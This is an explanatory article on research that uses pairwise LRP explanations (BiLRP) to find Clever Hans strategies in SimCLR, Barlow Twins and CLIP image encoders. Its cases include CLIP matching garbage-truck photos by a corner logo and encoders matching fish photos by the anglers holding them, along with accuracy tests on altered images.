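# Clever Hans strategies in self-supervised and CLIP image encoders, as shown by pairwise explanations

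## How does an encoder judge two images similar, and how is that judgement explained?

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which other models use instead of the pixels. Encoders are popular because labels are scarce. A hospital with a few hundred labelled X-rays cannot train a large network from scratch, but it can pass the X-rays through an existing encoder and train a small downstream classifier on the embeddings. This works if images that belong together get similar embeddings, but they can get similar embeddings for a bad reason. Two photographs of garbage trucks may match because both show a garbage truck or because both have the same logo in the corner. As long as every photograph of a garbage truck has the logo, nobody will notice which one caused the match.

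Researchers call the second case a Clever Hans strategy, meaning that the output is correct but rests on a feature irrelevant to the task. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such strategies in four encoders (SimCLR, Barlow Twins, CLIP and PubMedCLIP) and in several anomaly detectors, which are models that flag unusual images. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. For the encoders, the team mainly used pairwise explanations, which divide the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image.

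The similarity in question is a dot product. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the embedding of picture $x$ and $\Phi_k(x)$ for its $k$-th number, or dimension. The similarity score of two pictures is then

$$y = \langle \Phi(x), \Phi(x') \rangle = \sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x').$$

The dot product multiplies two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, so the score is high when both images produce large values in the same dimensions. It also grows with the size of the embeddings, which cosine similarity avoids by first scaling both to length one. Neither score shows where in the image a value came from.

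### How SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP learn

SimCLR and Barlow Twins use self-supervised learning, in which the training task comes from the unlabelled images themselves, for example matching two crops of one photograph. CLIP learns from captions that people wrote, but not as labels for a fixed set of classes. Kauffmann and colleagues count both approaches as unsupervised learning.

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced SimCLR. Training takes a batch of $N$ pictures and makes two random variants of each by cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. The encoder, by default a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer image network), turns each variant into a vector $h$ of 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$. For two variants $i$ and $j$ of the same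 picture the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near matches from distant ones. The loss falls when the two variants resemble each other more than either resembles the other $2(N-1)$ variants in the batch. At the largest batch size that Chen and colleagues tried, 8,192 pictures, each matching pair competes with 16,382 mismatches.

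This task has shortcuts of its own. Crops of one photograph tend to share their colours, and Chen and colleagues showed that colour histograms alone are enough to tell pictures apart. They conjectured that a network could solve the matching task that way and learn little else, so they distorted the colours when training SimCLR. Raising the distortion from an eighth of the normal strength to the normal strength increased the accuracy of a linear classifier on the embeddings from 59.6% to 63.2% on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The same change lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. They also removed a shortcut in batch normalization, a kind of layer that rescales activations by the mean and variance of the current batch. When both variants of a picture were on the same processor, the network could use those statistics to match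 them. Spurious features, which go with the right answer in the available data without determining it, were therefore a practical problem for SimCLR from the start. The remedies dealt with the shortcuts its designers had thought of, but a network can still match two variants by any other feature that survives cropping and recolouring, whether or not a later user cares about that feature.

After training, users discard the projection head and keep $h$, which can hold information that the head's output $z$ lacks. When Chen and colleagues trained small networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, accuracy was 67.6% from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where chance is 25%. The training loss acts on cosine similarities between $z$ vectors, so a dot product between $h$ vectors is a by-product of training and can respond to features that the head removes.

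Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, reached a similar end without any mismatched pairs. Their method also makes two distorted variants of every picture in a batch, but it then compares dimensions instead of pictures. For each pair of dimensions $i$ and $j$ it computes the correlation $C_{ij}$, taken over the batch, between dimension $i$ on the first variants and dimension $j$ on the second. The loss is

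$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2,$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.005. The first term pushes each dimension to agree with itself across the two variants, and the second pushes different dimensions apart, so that they do not all carry the same information. Both matter. In runs of 300 epochs the full loss gave 71.4% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, the first term alone 57.3%, and the second alone 0.1%, which is what one gets from guessing among a thousand classes. Here too an extra network sits on top of the encoder during training, and the encoder's own 2,048 outputs, which Zbontar and colleagues call representations, go to downstream tasks. The distortions again include cropping and colour changes, so the opening for irrelevant but durable features is much the same as in SimCLR.

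CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Given a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, training computes the similarity of all $N \times N$ picture-caption pairs. It raises the similarity of the true pairs and lowers that of the rest, both from picture to caption and from caption to picture (*Generative Models*, 2026). *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024) gives the size of the training set as 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Training never compares two pictures directly. Two pictures end up with similar embeddings because the features that helped to find the caption of one also helped to find the caption of the other.

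PubMedCLIP is CLIP with further training (fine-tuning) on ROCO, a collection of captioned radiology images. Kauffmann and colleagues used published weights for all four encoders and chose a ResNet-50-based version of each, so that the architectures would be roughly the same. The match is not exact because CLIP's version modifies the original network. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, describes several changes, including a final layer that uses attention (a learned weighting of image positions) instead of a plain average. The training data also differ, since CLIP was trained on captioned web images and the other two general-purpose encoders on ImageNet photographs. A difference between CLIP and SimCLR can therefore come from the training objective, the data or, less probably, the final layer.

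### The horse and the source tag

Clever Hans was a horse that could supposedly do sums and gave the right answers by scraping a hoof. According to heise online's *Smart Hans effect*, Hans could tell from his trainer when to stop, and he could not repeat the feat without the trainer.

The best-known machine version also involves horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with an image classifier built on Fisher vectors, a method that does not use a deep network. Both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The group then computed heatmaps showing which pixels had contributed to the answer "horse". The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector classifier's highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that gave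 the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag. It had gone unnoticed because nobody looks through ten thousand photographs, and test accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pictures carried the tag as well.

A heatmap alone is only a hint, so the group edited the images to get more convincing evidence. Cutting the tag out of horse images weakened the Fisher-vector classifier's answer considerably and left the deep network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". The deep network also used an irrelevant cue. When Lapuschkin and colleagues automatically clustered its heatmaps, they found that it partly relied on the artificial padding at the edges of the image to recognise aeroplanes. They had missed this when looking through the heatmaps by eye.

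An encoder is harder to explain than a classifier because it outputs a long list of unnamed numbers rather than a score for a class such as "horse" that could be traced back to pixels. A Clever Hans strategy uses features irrelevant to the task, so identifying one requires a task. Matching two images by their logos, for example, is a mistake when sorting trucks but correct when sorting pictures by publisher. Kauffmann and colleagues supply the task by choosing pairs from the same class, such as two COVID-positive X-rays, and asking whether the similarity comes from the features that make them members of that class.

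### Dividing the score among pairs of regions

The heatmaps in the horse study came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. The method begins with one output of the network and passes its value back layer by layer until it arrives at the pixels. At each step a neuron hands its share down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. In one common version, neuron $j$ receives

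$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{c_{jk}}{\sum_i c_{ik}}\, R_k, \qquad c_{jk} = a_j \bigl(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})\bigr),$$

where $c_{jk}$ measures what neuron $j$ contributed to neuron $k$ in the layer above, $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ the weight of the connection between the two, and $R_k$ the share that neuron $k$ has to hand down. The sum over $i$ takes in every neuron that feeds neuron $k$. The constant $\gamma$ gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes the heatmaps less noisy. In the ideal case the pixel scores add up to the output with which the procedure began.

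Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended LRP to similarity. Why the result has to be about pairs is easiest to see in a toy encoder that only multiplies the pixels by a matrix $W$. Its similarity score is

$$y = \langle Wx, Wx' \rangle = \sum_{i,i'} \langle W_{:,i}, W_{:,i'} \rangle\, x_i\, x'_{i'},$$

with $W_{:,i}$ the column of the matrix that belongs to pixel $i$. Each term contains one pixel from the first picture and one from the second. There is no term for a single pixel, so it makes little sense to ask how much the logo in the first picture added to the score without also asking what it met in the second. Real encoders are not linear, but Eberle and colleagues derived a rule that passes relevance from pairs of neurons in one layer to pairs in the layer below, in the same spirit as ordinary LRP. They named the method BiLRP.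 Because it works with products of two features, people also call its output a second-order explanation.

Tracking every pair of neurons through a deep network would take far too much memory. Fortunately the calculation factorises, and a user can get exactly the same answer from ordinary LRP software. One runs LRP on the first picture once for each dimension of the embedding, which gives one heatmap per dimension, and does the same for the second picture. Then, for each dimension, one multiplies every entry of the first heatmap by every entry of the second, and finally one adds the resulting tables over all dimensions:

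$$\mathrm{BiLRP}(y) = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')).$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying each entry on its left by each entry on its right. This gives a table with a row for each pixel of one image and a column for each pixel of the other.

The table adds up to the score if each heatmap for dimension $k$ sums to the value of that dimension. Multiplying every entry of one image's heatmap by every entry of the other's and summing the products then gives $\Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$, and adding over $k$ gives the score $y$. Eberle and colleagues proved that the table adds up to the score for networks of ReLU layers (layers that replace negative values with zero) in which all biases are zero. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds regardless of the image, so its contribution to the output doesn't come from any pixel.

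The encoders in the Berlin study do not meet that condition. ResNet-50 contains batch normalization, which at test time rescales its input and adds a constant (*Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2020). LRP software usually merges these layers into their neighbours first, which turns the constants into biases. Many LRP rules also add a small number to the denominator so that a sum close to zero does not inflate the shares; *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the formula. CLIP's attention layer is not a ReLU layer. For these models, the parts add up to the score only approximately, and the gaps compound. If every heatmap accounted for 90% of its dimension, the pairs would account for 81% of the score.

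The division is not unique either. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that some LRP rules produce different heatmaps for networks that compute the same function, depending partly on how the software treats batch normalization. The method can still be useful for telling a logo from a truck, where the regions are large and far apart, but small differences should be interpreted with caution. Separate tests are needed to show whether a model depends on the highlighted regions.

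Kauffmann and colleagues computed their explanations using Zennit, a software package for LRP, with its default LRP parameters. The default for $\gamma$ is 0.25, according to *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022). *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) describes Zennit's composites, which are ready-made sets of rules. The preprint's methods section does not specify which composite they used, so repeating the analysis exactly requires checking the published code.

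The tables were too large to read directly, since pairing every pixel in one 224 by 224 picture with every pixel in another gives about 2.5 billion pairs. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore pooled the pixels into patches and drew lines between patches of the two pictures, leaving out lines with values close to zero. They do not state the patch size or the cut-off in the methods section. With the 8 by 8 pixel patches that Eberle and colleagues used in their own work, there would still be 614,656 possible lines. A drawing with a dozen bold lines between two logos shows where the largest single contributions are, but not how much of the score comes from the hundreds of thousands of lines left out.

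Pairwise explanations also take a lot of computing time, because an encoder with 2,048 dimensions needs 2,048 LRP runs per picture. Eberle and colleagues reduced the number of runs by randomly projecting the embedding onto 100 dimensions, and found that the explanations were still detailed enough.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical encoder with only two dimensions, dimension 1 responds to a logo and dimension 2 to a truck. Two photographs, each showing a garbage truck with a logo in the corner, have the embeddings (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their similarity score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7.

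Suppose LRP traces dimension 1 entirely to the logo in both pictures and dimension 2 entirely to the truck. The heatmaps for dimension 1 then show a relevance of 3 on the first logo and 2 on the second, so the logo–logo pair gets their product, 6. The heatmaps for dimension 2 show a relevance of 1 on each truck, so the truck–truck pair gets 1.

| | Logo in picture 2 | Truck in picture 2 |
|---|---|---|
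| **Logo in picture 1** | 6 | 0 |
| **Truck in picture 1** | 0 | 1 |

The logos contribute six sevenths of the score. The pictures do belong together, so the score should be high, but it is high mostly for the wrong reason. Cosine similarity would hide the problem just as well, since it is 0.99 here and the logos still contribute six sevenths of it.

Real heatmaps are less tidy. If LRP assigned 2.5 of the first picture's 3 to the logo and 0.5 to the truck, perhaps because the truck has lettering on its side, the logo–logo entry would fall to 5 and a new entry of 1 would link the truck in picture 1 to the logo in picture 2, leaving the total at 7. Two separate heatmaps, one for each picture, could not show this kind of link.

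### From similarity to classification

A flaw in an encoder matters because of what people build on it. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute to which several of the researchers belong, warned that the effect can spread through all the specialised models that rest on a compromised encoder. For one common kind of downstream classifier, the linear support vector machine (SVM), the route is easy to write down. Such a classifier computes $f(x) = w^\top \Phi(x) + \theta$ and decides by the sign of the result. Training makes the weight vector $w$ a combination of the embeddings of the training pictures, $w = \sum_i \alpha_i \Phi(x_i)$, and substituting this gives

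$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i) + \theta.$$

Here $k(x, x_i)$ is the similarity score between the new picture and training picture $i$, the same dot product that BiLRP explains. The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is positive for training pictures of one class and negative for the other, though many are zero, and $\theta$ is a constant. Kauffmann and colleagues use this identity for their chest X-ray classifier. An SVM's decision is a weighted sum of similarities, so if the similarities depend on logos, it seems that the decision must too.

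A feature that contributes strongly to every similarity need not affect the classifier, because the coefficients have different signs and the contributions can cancel in the sum. With the toy encoder and one training picture per class, $w$ points along the difference between the two embeddings. If the positive example is the garbage truck with its logo, (3, 1), and the negative example is an empty street with the same logo, (3, 0), the difference is (0, 1) and the classifier ignores logos. A new picture at (2, 1) has a similarity of 7 to the truck and 6 to the street, and the difference of 1 comes from the truck feature. If the negative example is instead a moving van without a logo, (0, 1), the difference is (3, 0) and the classifier uses only logos. Only the classifier's training data differs between the two cases, while the encoder and the explanation of the similarity between the two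 garbage trucks stay the same.

The in-between case is probably more common, and there the encoder does influence which feature the classifier relies on. Suppose the negative example is an empty street without a logo, (0, 0), so that truck and logo separate the classes equally well. The difference between the positive and negative examples is then (3, 1). On the positive training picture, the logo now supplies nine tenths of $w^\top \Phi(x)$ and the truck one tenth. Training an SVM favors small weights, and a feature that is large in the embedding can separate the classes with a smaller weight than a faint one can. A feature that dominates similarity therefore has an advantage in classification, though suitable training data can remove it. Kauffmann and colleagues used linear-softmax classifiers for their ImageNet tasks. The preprint does not write out the identity for those, but they can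 reweight features in the same way.

Reweighting also cannot recover a feature that the embedding lacks. Eberle and colleagues found what may be an example in VGG-16, an older image network trained on labels. BiLRP showed that face similarity in its last feature layer, layer 31, came from little more than the eyes and nose, while at layer 17 it drew on much more of the face. They suspected that layer 31 had lost too much information to tell people apart, and tested this by training SVMs on both layers. Accuracy was 62% at layer 17 and 19% at layer 31 on one set of faces, and 92% and 75% on another. These results fit the explanations, but layer 31's coarse resolution may also account for some of the gap. It keeps only a two-by-two grid of positions for a face image of 64 by 64 pixels, and a classifier might do badly on that whatever features the network had matched.

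## What did SimCLR, Barlow Twins and CLIP rely on when they matched images?

Kauffmann and colleagues examined the three general-purpose encoders on two groups of ImageNet classes: eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They used BiLRP to explain image pairs that include garbage trucks and coho, a salmon that often appears in these photographs with the person who caught it.

For a pair of garbage truck pictures, CLIP's similarity score came from a text logo in the lower left corner of both, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. In the fish pictures, all three encoders relied on the people and hardly responded to the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues also explained a supervised baseline, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels, which did better on both the trucks and the fish.

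| Encoder | Garbage trucks | Fish |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text logo in the corner | Human faces |
| SimCLR | The truck | Human bodies |
| Barlow Twins | The truck | Human bodies |
| Supervised baseline | Mostly the truck, but with links between unlike parts | Mostly the fish |

The logo finding concerns only CLIP, although the caption under the preprint's main examples describes "unsupervised models" in general as relying on logos and people. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that earlier work had already found supervised models relying on logos in this class.

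The baseline also had an advantage because it learned labels for classes that include garbage truck and coho. Nothing in the other three models' training marked the fish as more important than the person holding it, and Kauffmann and colleagues accept that human features may be useful for many tasks other than sorting fish. Still, SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from the same ImageNet photographs as the baseline, so the difference in what they matched probably comes from how they learned. The comparison is weaker for CLIP, which learned from other pictures.

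The baseline also made odd matches, linking the wheels of one truck to the roof of the other. Kauffmann and colleagues suspect overfitting, where the network matches anything that belongs to a garbage truck without distinguishing the parts. This doesn't matter for naming the class, but such an encoder would be poor at finding trucks with similar wheels.

All of these results come from selected image pairs, so they show that such matches occur but not how often. ImageNet has 50 test pictures of garbage trucks, which makes 1,225 possible pairs in that class, and the preprint does not report how many of them CLIP matches by a logo, or how often SimCLR matches two coho pictures by the people in them. The preprint's claim that Clever Hans effects are "widespread" in unsupervised learning has to rest on other evidence, mainly the drops in accuracy on altered or selected images and the results for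 X-rays and anomaly detectors.

### Do the embeddings group by logo or by person?

Kauffmann and colleagues went beyond the selected pairs in one check. They inserted a logo into a copy of every truck picture, then plotted the originals and copies together using t-SNE, a method that places embeddings on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours close. If an encoder barely responded to the logo, each copy should land near its original. The maps for SimCLR, Barlow Twins and the baseline showed no sign that the logo had much effect. On CLIP's map, the pictures with an inserted logo formed separate clusters, so adding a logo was enough to move a picture away from its original and towards other pictures with logos.

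This is good evidence, because the inserted logo was the only difference between the two sets. The fish maps are harder to interpret, because the group did not insert anything into those pictures. They used Faster R-CNN, an object detector, to find the pictures that contained a person, and coloured the maps to show which ones did. Pictures with people lay close together in every model, including the supervised baseline, which had mostly matched the fish in the BiLRP examples.

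One possible reason for the disagreement is that people appear more often in some classes than in others. They are most common in six of the sixteen (barracouta, coho, tench, sturgeon, gar and stingray), so an encoder that grouped pictures only by species would also group many of the pictures with people. A map of a single species, with and without people, would help to distinguish grouping by species from grouping by the presence of people.

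Even a clean t-SNE cluster shows only that a feature is prominent in the embedding, not which part of the picture produced it or whether a downstream classifier will use it. Whoever makes the map also has to choose what to colour, so they must already suspect the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues make this point about their X-ray maps. It is the main argument for running BiLRP first, because BiLRP can reveal a logo that nobody was looking for, and t-SNE can then show whether it matters across the whole set.

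### Why a person might win over a fish

Kauffmann and colleagues suspect that SimCLR and Barlow Twins ignored a logo in the corner of the picture because they were trained to match random crops. A feature helps to match two crops only if it appears in both. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as high as the picture and is equally likely to land anywhere within it. Every crop then contains the exact centre, but only 1% contain a spot near the corner, 5% of the way in from the two nearest edges. Both crops of a pair contain that spot once in 10,000 times. Larger crops narrow the gap, but a logo in the corner remains a poor clue for matching.

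That accounts for the trucks but explains the fish less well. Anglers tend to hold the fish in front of the body, where both are near the centre, so something else must explain the reliance on the person.

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, studied what happens when two features compete. They worked mostly with SimCLR and other contrastive methods, which train on both matching and mismatched pairs. In one experiment they put two handwritten digits on a 112 by 112 pixel canvas. The first digit was always 20 pixels wide, and the second ranged from 20 to 80. They trained a small ResNet with SimCLR on random crops of these images, then trained linear classifiers to identify a single digit of each size from the embedding.

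When both digits were small, accuracy on the first digit was 98.7%. It fell to 87.5% when the second digit was 50 pixels wide, to 24.9% at 60 pixels and to 20.3% at 80, where an untrained network got 16.5%. Accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. Researchers call this feature suppression. Lowering the temperature in SimCLR's loss helped somewhat, but accuracy on the small digit still fell to 39.9%.

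A supervised network trained with the same kind of cropping kept the small digit at 99.0% accuracy, so cropping alone did not erase it. A network lost the small digit when it had to match crops with each other and could do so using only the large digit. An angler is usually larger than a fish, so this experiment is fairly similar to what BiLRP showed.

However, the same study contains evidence that having several objects in a picture is not enough to suppress any of them. With digits of equal size, SimCLR scored 98.9% whether there were eight on the canvas or one.

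A feature can also become dominant for reasons other than size. Chen, Luo and Li also overlaid ImageNet photographs with a digit, repeated at nine fixed places. As they increased the number of different digits in the training set, SimCLR's embeddings became better at identifying digits and much worse at identifying ImageNet classes. A supervised network's accuracy on those classes hardly changed. A digit is easy to learn and, with nine copies, likely to survive cropping, which seems to have been enough to make it dominant.

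These pictures are artificial, as Chen, Luo and Li say. Their small digit also almost vanished from the embedding, whereas classifiers built on SimCLR and Barlow Twins still sort the sixteen kinds of fish with more than 80% accuracy, which would be hard to do without fish features. "Suppressed" is therefore probably too strong a word for the fish features, at least in the sense of the digit experiment. They seem to be in the embedding but too weak to contribute much to a match between two pictures of anglers.

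### What the loss permits

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, asked whether better training would solve the problem, and found that minimising the loss does not prevent an encoder from suppressing features. A feature is suppressed, in their definition, if its value makes no difference to the distribution of embeddings. Under idealised assumptions, including independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited supply of mismatched pictures, they proved that for any feature, one encoder with the lowest possible loss suppresses it and another distinguishes all its values. So even an encoder that does the training task perfectly may not represent the fish.

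They then trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values for each. Encoders with a lower loss tended to identify colour better but shape and texture worse. They saw a similar conflict in seven encoders trained on photographs of objects with digits pasted over them, where those with a lower loss tended to recognise digits better and objects worse.

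The features an encoder learns depend partly on which pictures it has to tell apart. Robinson and colleagues proved that if all the pictures being compared share a feature, an encoder that minimises the loss will ignore it. This suggests how an encoder could come to match fish pictures by the human bodies in them, without any mislabelled pictures. Most pictures in an ordinary ImageNet batch show neither fish nor anglers, so a person in the middle already rules out many of the mismatches. In a batch made up entirely of anglers, the presence of a person would be useless and the encoder would have to use something else, perhaps the fish.

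In the colour, shape and texture experiment, making the mismatched pairs harder to tell apart changed what the encoders learned, but one feature improved at the expense of another. The group therefore altered the loss, using a method called implicit feature modification. It lowers the similarity of each matching pair and raises that of each mismatched pair by a fixed amount before computing the loss, so the encoder has to find more evidence for a match. Without changing the images, this improved recognition of all the features together at each of the three temperatures they tried. The result supports the idea that the training objective influences which features an encoder keeps.

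A later analysis, *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023), adds embedding size as a factor. It proves that when the embedding has too few dimensions, irrelevant features that distinguish examples well can suppress the feature that defines the class. In its experiments on digits with extra random bits, larger embeddings reduced the suppression. It's unclear how far this applies to the Berlin study, since SimCLR's loss acts on the projection head's shorter output, not on the embedding.

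Barlow Twins needs separate evidence because its loss has no mismatched pairs. Chen, Luo and Li ran preliminary tests on BYOL, another method without them. They added image channels containing a random number that was the same in both crops, and BYOL also suffered from suppression. Barlow Twins could plausibly have the same problem, but they did not test that method.

### Has anyone changed the cropping?

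Kauffmann and colleagues used published weights, so they could not vary the training crops and see how the matches changed. Selvaraju, Desai and colleagues (2020) ran the closest experiment in *CASTing Your Model*. They used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects, to train MoCo, a contrastive method that takes its mismatches from a queue of earlier pictures. In one version, each crop had to cover at least a fifth of the area that an automatic method had marked as containing the important objects.

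The group tested the encoders, with a linear classifier on top, on pictures whose backgrounds had been swapped. Accuracy was 30.4% with ordinary cropping and 39.1% with constrained cropping, compared with 72.6% and 74.8% on the original pictures. Swapping the backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points with ordinary cropping and 36 with constrained cropping. This suggests that the crops affect how much an encoder relies on the background.

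Their heatmaps showed no such change. Selvaraju and colleagues measured how much the marked objects overlapped with the regions that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based heatmap method, highlighted as important for matching two crops. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.24 with either kind of cropping. It rose to 0.41 when they added a loss term that penalised heatmaps for missing the objects, which is unsurprising because the term trains the heatmap directly. With this term, accuracy on objects against plain black rose from 33.7% to 43.3%, but accuracy on the swapped backgrounds was 39.9%, hardly better than with the crops alone.

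So changing the crops made the classifier less vulnerable to new backgrounds without visibly changing the explanation. This is encouraging for the cropping account but only indirect evidence, because the experiment used a different method from SimCLR and tested backgrounds, while the claim is about people and fish. A direct test would be to train SimCLR twice with different crops and apply BiLRP to both models on the same images of anglers.

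Other work on cropping leaves this question open. *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that crops chosen around objects improve classification, detection and segmentation, but an encoder can improve at these tasks while relying just as much on irrelevant features. *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation* (2021) found that cropping around the true object boxes often made learning worse. It also proposes replacing the background in one of the two matching images, so that they share little besides the object. For a picture of a person with a fish, this would help only if the method treated the person as background.

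### Does caption matching reward text and faces?

For CLIP, by contrast, Kauffmann and colleagues argue that text and faces often help it find the right caption. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, which summarises the journal version, also describes CLIP as placing too much emphasis on both.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, tested CLIP's reliance on text in images. They first examined LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, and found text in 54.6% of the pictures. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% allowing for small errors in the automatic reading. An encoder can match many of these pairs by reading the text, without recognising anything else.

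They then erased text from the pictures and measured how well a released version of CLIP still matched them to their captions. Erasing words that also appeared in the caption lowered the average similarity from 0.336 to 0.299. Erasing areas where other pictures had text only lowered it to 0.334, so damage to the picture does not explain the larger drop. This version of CLIP uses a vision transformer, while the Berlin study used a ResNet-50 version.

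Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models, some with a ResNet-50, on different selections of three million pairs. Those trained only on pictures with text were the best at matching written words to pictures of those words. Performance on other tasks depended heavily on the captions. When every picture contained text but no caption repeated it, the ResNet-50 model scored 19.3% on ImageNet without further training, close to the 20.4% it scored when trained on a random selection. When at least 30% of each caption's words appeared in the picture, it scored 3.1%. Raising the share of repeated words further did not make the models better at matching words to pictures of them. Lin and colleagues suggest that the shorter captions in those selections may be responsible.

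These results support the caption account, but they complicate Kauffmann and colleagues' conclusion that Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning come less from the data than from the learning algorithm. The two are hard to separate in CLIP's reliance on text, because matching images to captions rewards reading only to the extent that captions repeat what is written in the picture. When Lin and colleagues changed the image-caption pairs but kept the training objective and network the same, the resulting models differed in how much they relied on text.

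LAION is an imperfect stand-in for the collection on which OpenAI trained CLIP. Its makers used CLIP's scores to decide which pairs to keep, so CLIP's bias toward text may have raised the share of captions that repeat text in the picture. Lin and colleagues also checked CC12M, a collection built without CLIP, and found that 37% of the pictures contained text and about 6% of the caption words also appeared in the pictures. The shortcut therefore exists in data that CLIP did not filter, though it is less common there. Their tests also differ from the BiLRP analysis, which explained the similarity between two pictures rather than between a picture and a caption.

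CLIP also uses a contrastive loss, so text could in principle suppress other features, as the large digit did in SimCLR. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) cites earlier work that found unreasonably high CLIP similarity between pictures with different meanings, and relates this to feature suppression.

The evidence about faces is weaker, because Lin and colleagues varied the text but not the people. A caption that names the person in the picture would certainly reward recognising a face, but showing that this is why CLIP matched the faces of two people holding salmon would require a similar experiment with captions that never name anyone.

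## Did reliance on logos and people cause classification errors?

The logos and anglers that BiLRP had exposed did not necessarily cause mistakes, because a classifier can learn to cancel out a feature that dominates similarity. To check, Kauffmann and colleagues trained two classifiers on each encoder's embeddings, one for the eight truck classes and one for the sixteen fish classes. They computed heatmaps for these classifiers, then measured their accuracy on truck pictures they had altered and fish pictures they had selected.

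The classifiers are linear. For each class $c$, the classifier computes a score from the embedding and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$s_c(x) = w_c^\top \Phi(x) + b_c, \qquad p_c(x) = \frac{\exp(s_c(x))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'}(x))}.$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and the constants $b_c$ so that the correct class gets a high probability.

Kauffmann and colleagues computed the heatmaps with ordinary LRP, starting from the score of the correct class. In the classifier's own layer, they set $\gamma = 0$, the simplest form of the rule, so each embedding dimension receives a share of the score proportional to its term. The heatmaps showed the same pattern that BiLRP had shown for similarity. Only CLIP's classifier relied on the logo, and only the supervised baseline clearly relied on the fish rather than the person holding it.

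These heatmaps are closer to the decision than a similarity score is, but they can still mislead, because the prediction depends only on the differences between scores. If a person in the picture raised all sixteen fish scores by 2, the heatmap for coho would highlight the person even though the prediction would not change. Explaining the difference between two classes, such as coho and tench, would avoid this problem. One needs the accuracy figures to know whether the person affects the predictions when the heatmaps cover only the correct class.

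### A logo on every truck

The truck test set has 50 pictures per class, 400 in all. Kauffmann and colleagues added to every picture a logo similar to the one in the garbage truck class, then ran the classifiers again.

| Encoder | Original accuracy | Accuracy with logo | Extra errors (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 18 |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 1 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 |
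| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | 2 |

These accuracies come from the table in the preprint's supplement. The supplement's text gives higher figures for the original pictures (86.6% for CLIP, 85.7% for the baseline, 82.9% for Barlow Twins and 77.7% for SimCLR). The table is probably right, since all its truck figures correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 400, while 86.6% and 82.9% do not. The ranking on the original pictures is the same in both. The text also describes CLIP as the worst of the four with the logo present, but in the table only the supervised baseline does better than CLIP.

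Chance in the choice of test pictures is unlikely to explain the net loss of 18 correct classifications. The same 400 pictures were tested with and without a logo, so only those whose outcome changed add noise to the drop of 4.5 percentage points. If 18 went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the standard error is about one point and the drop is more than four times as large. If 34 got worse and 16 got better, the drop is still about two and a half standard errors. With two separate sets of 400 pictures, it would be only 1.7 standard errors. These calculations do not include the variation that would come from training the classifier again or using another logo.

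The better evidence is which wrong class the models chose. With the logo present, CLIP's classifier made 78 errors, and 43 of them (55.1%) were other trucks that it called garbage trucks. For each of the other models the share was below 15%, or at most 15 of SimCLR's 102 errors, 11 of Barlow Twins' 79 and 10 of the baseline's 67. Those shares are close to the one in eight (12.5%) expected if errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, while CLIP's is far above it.

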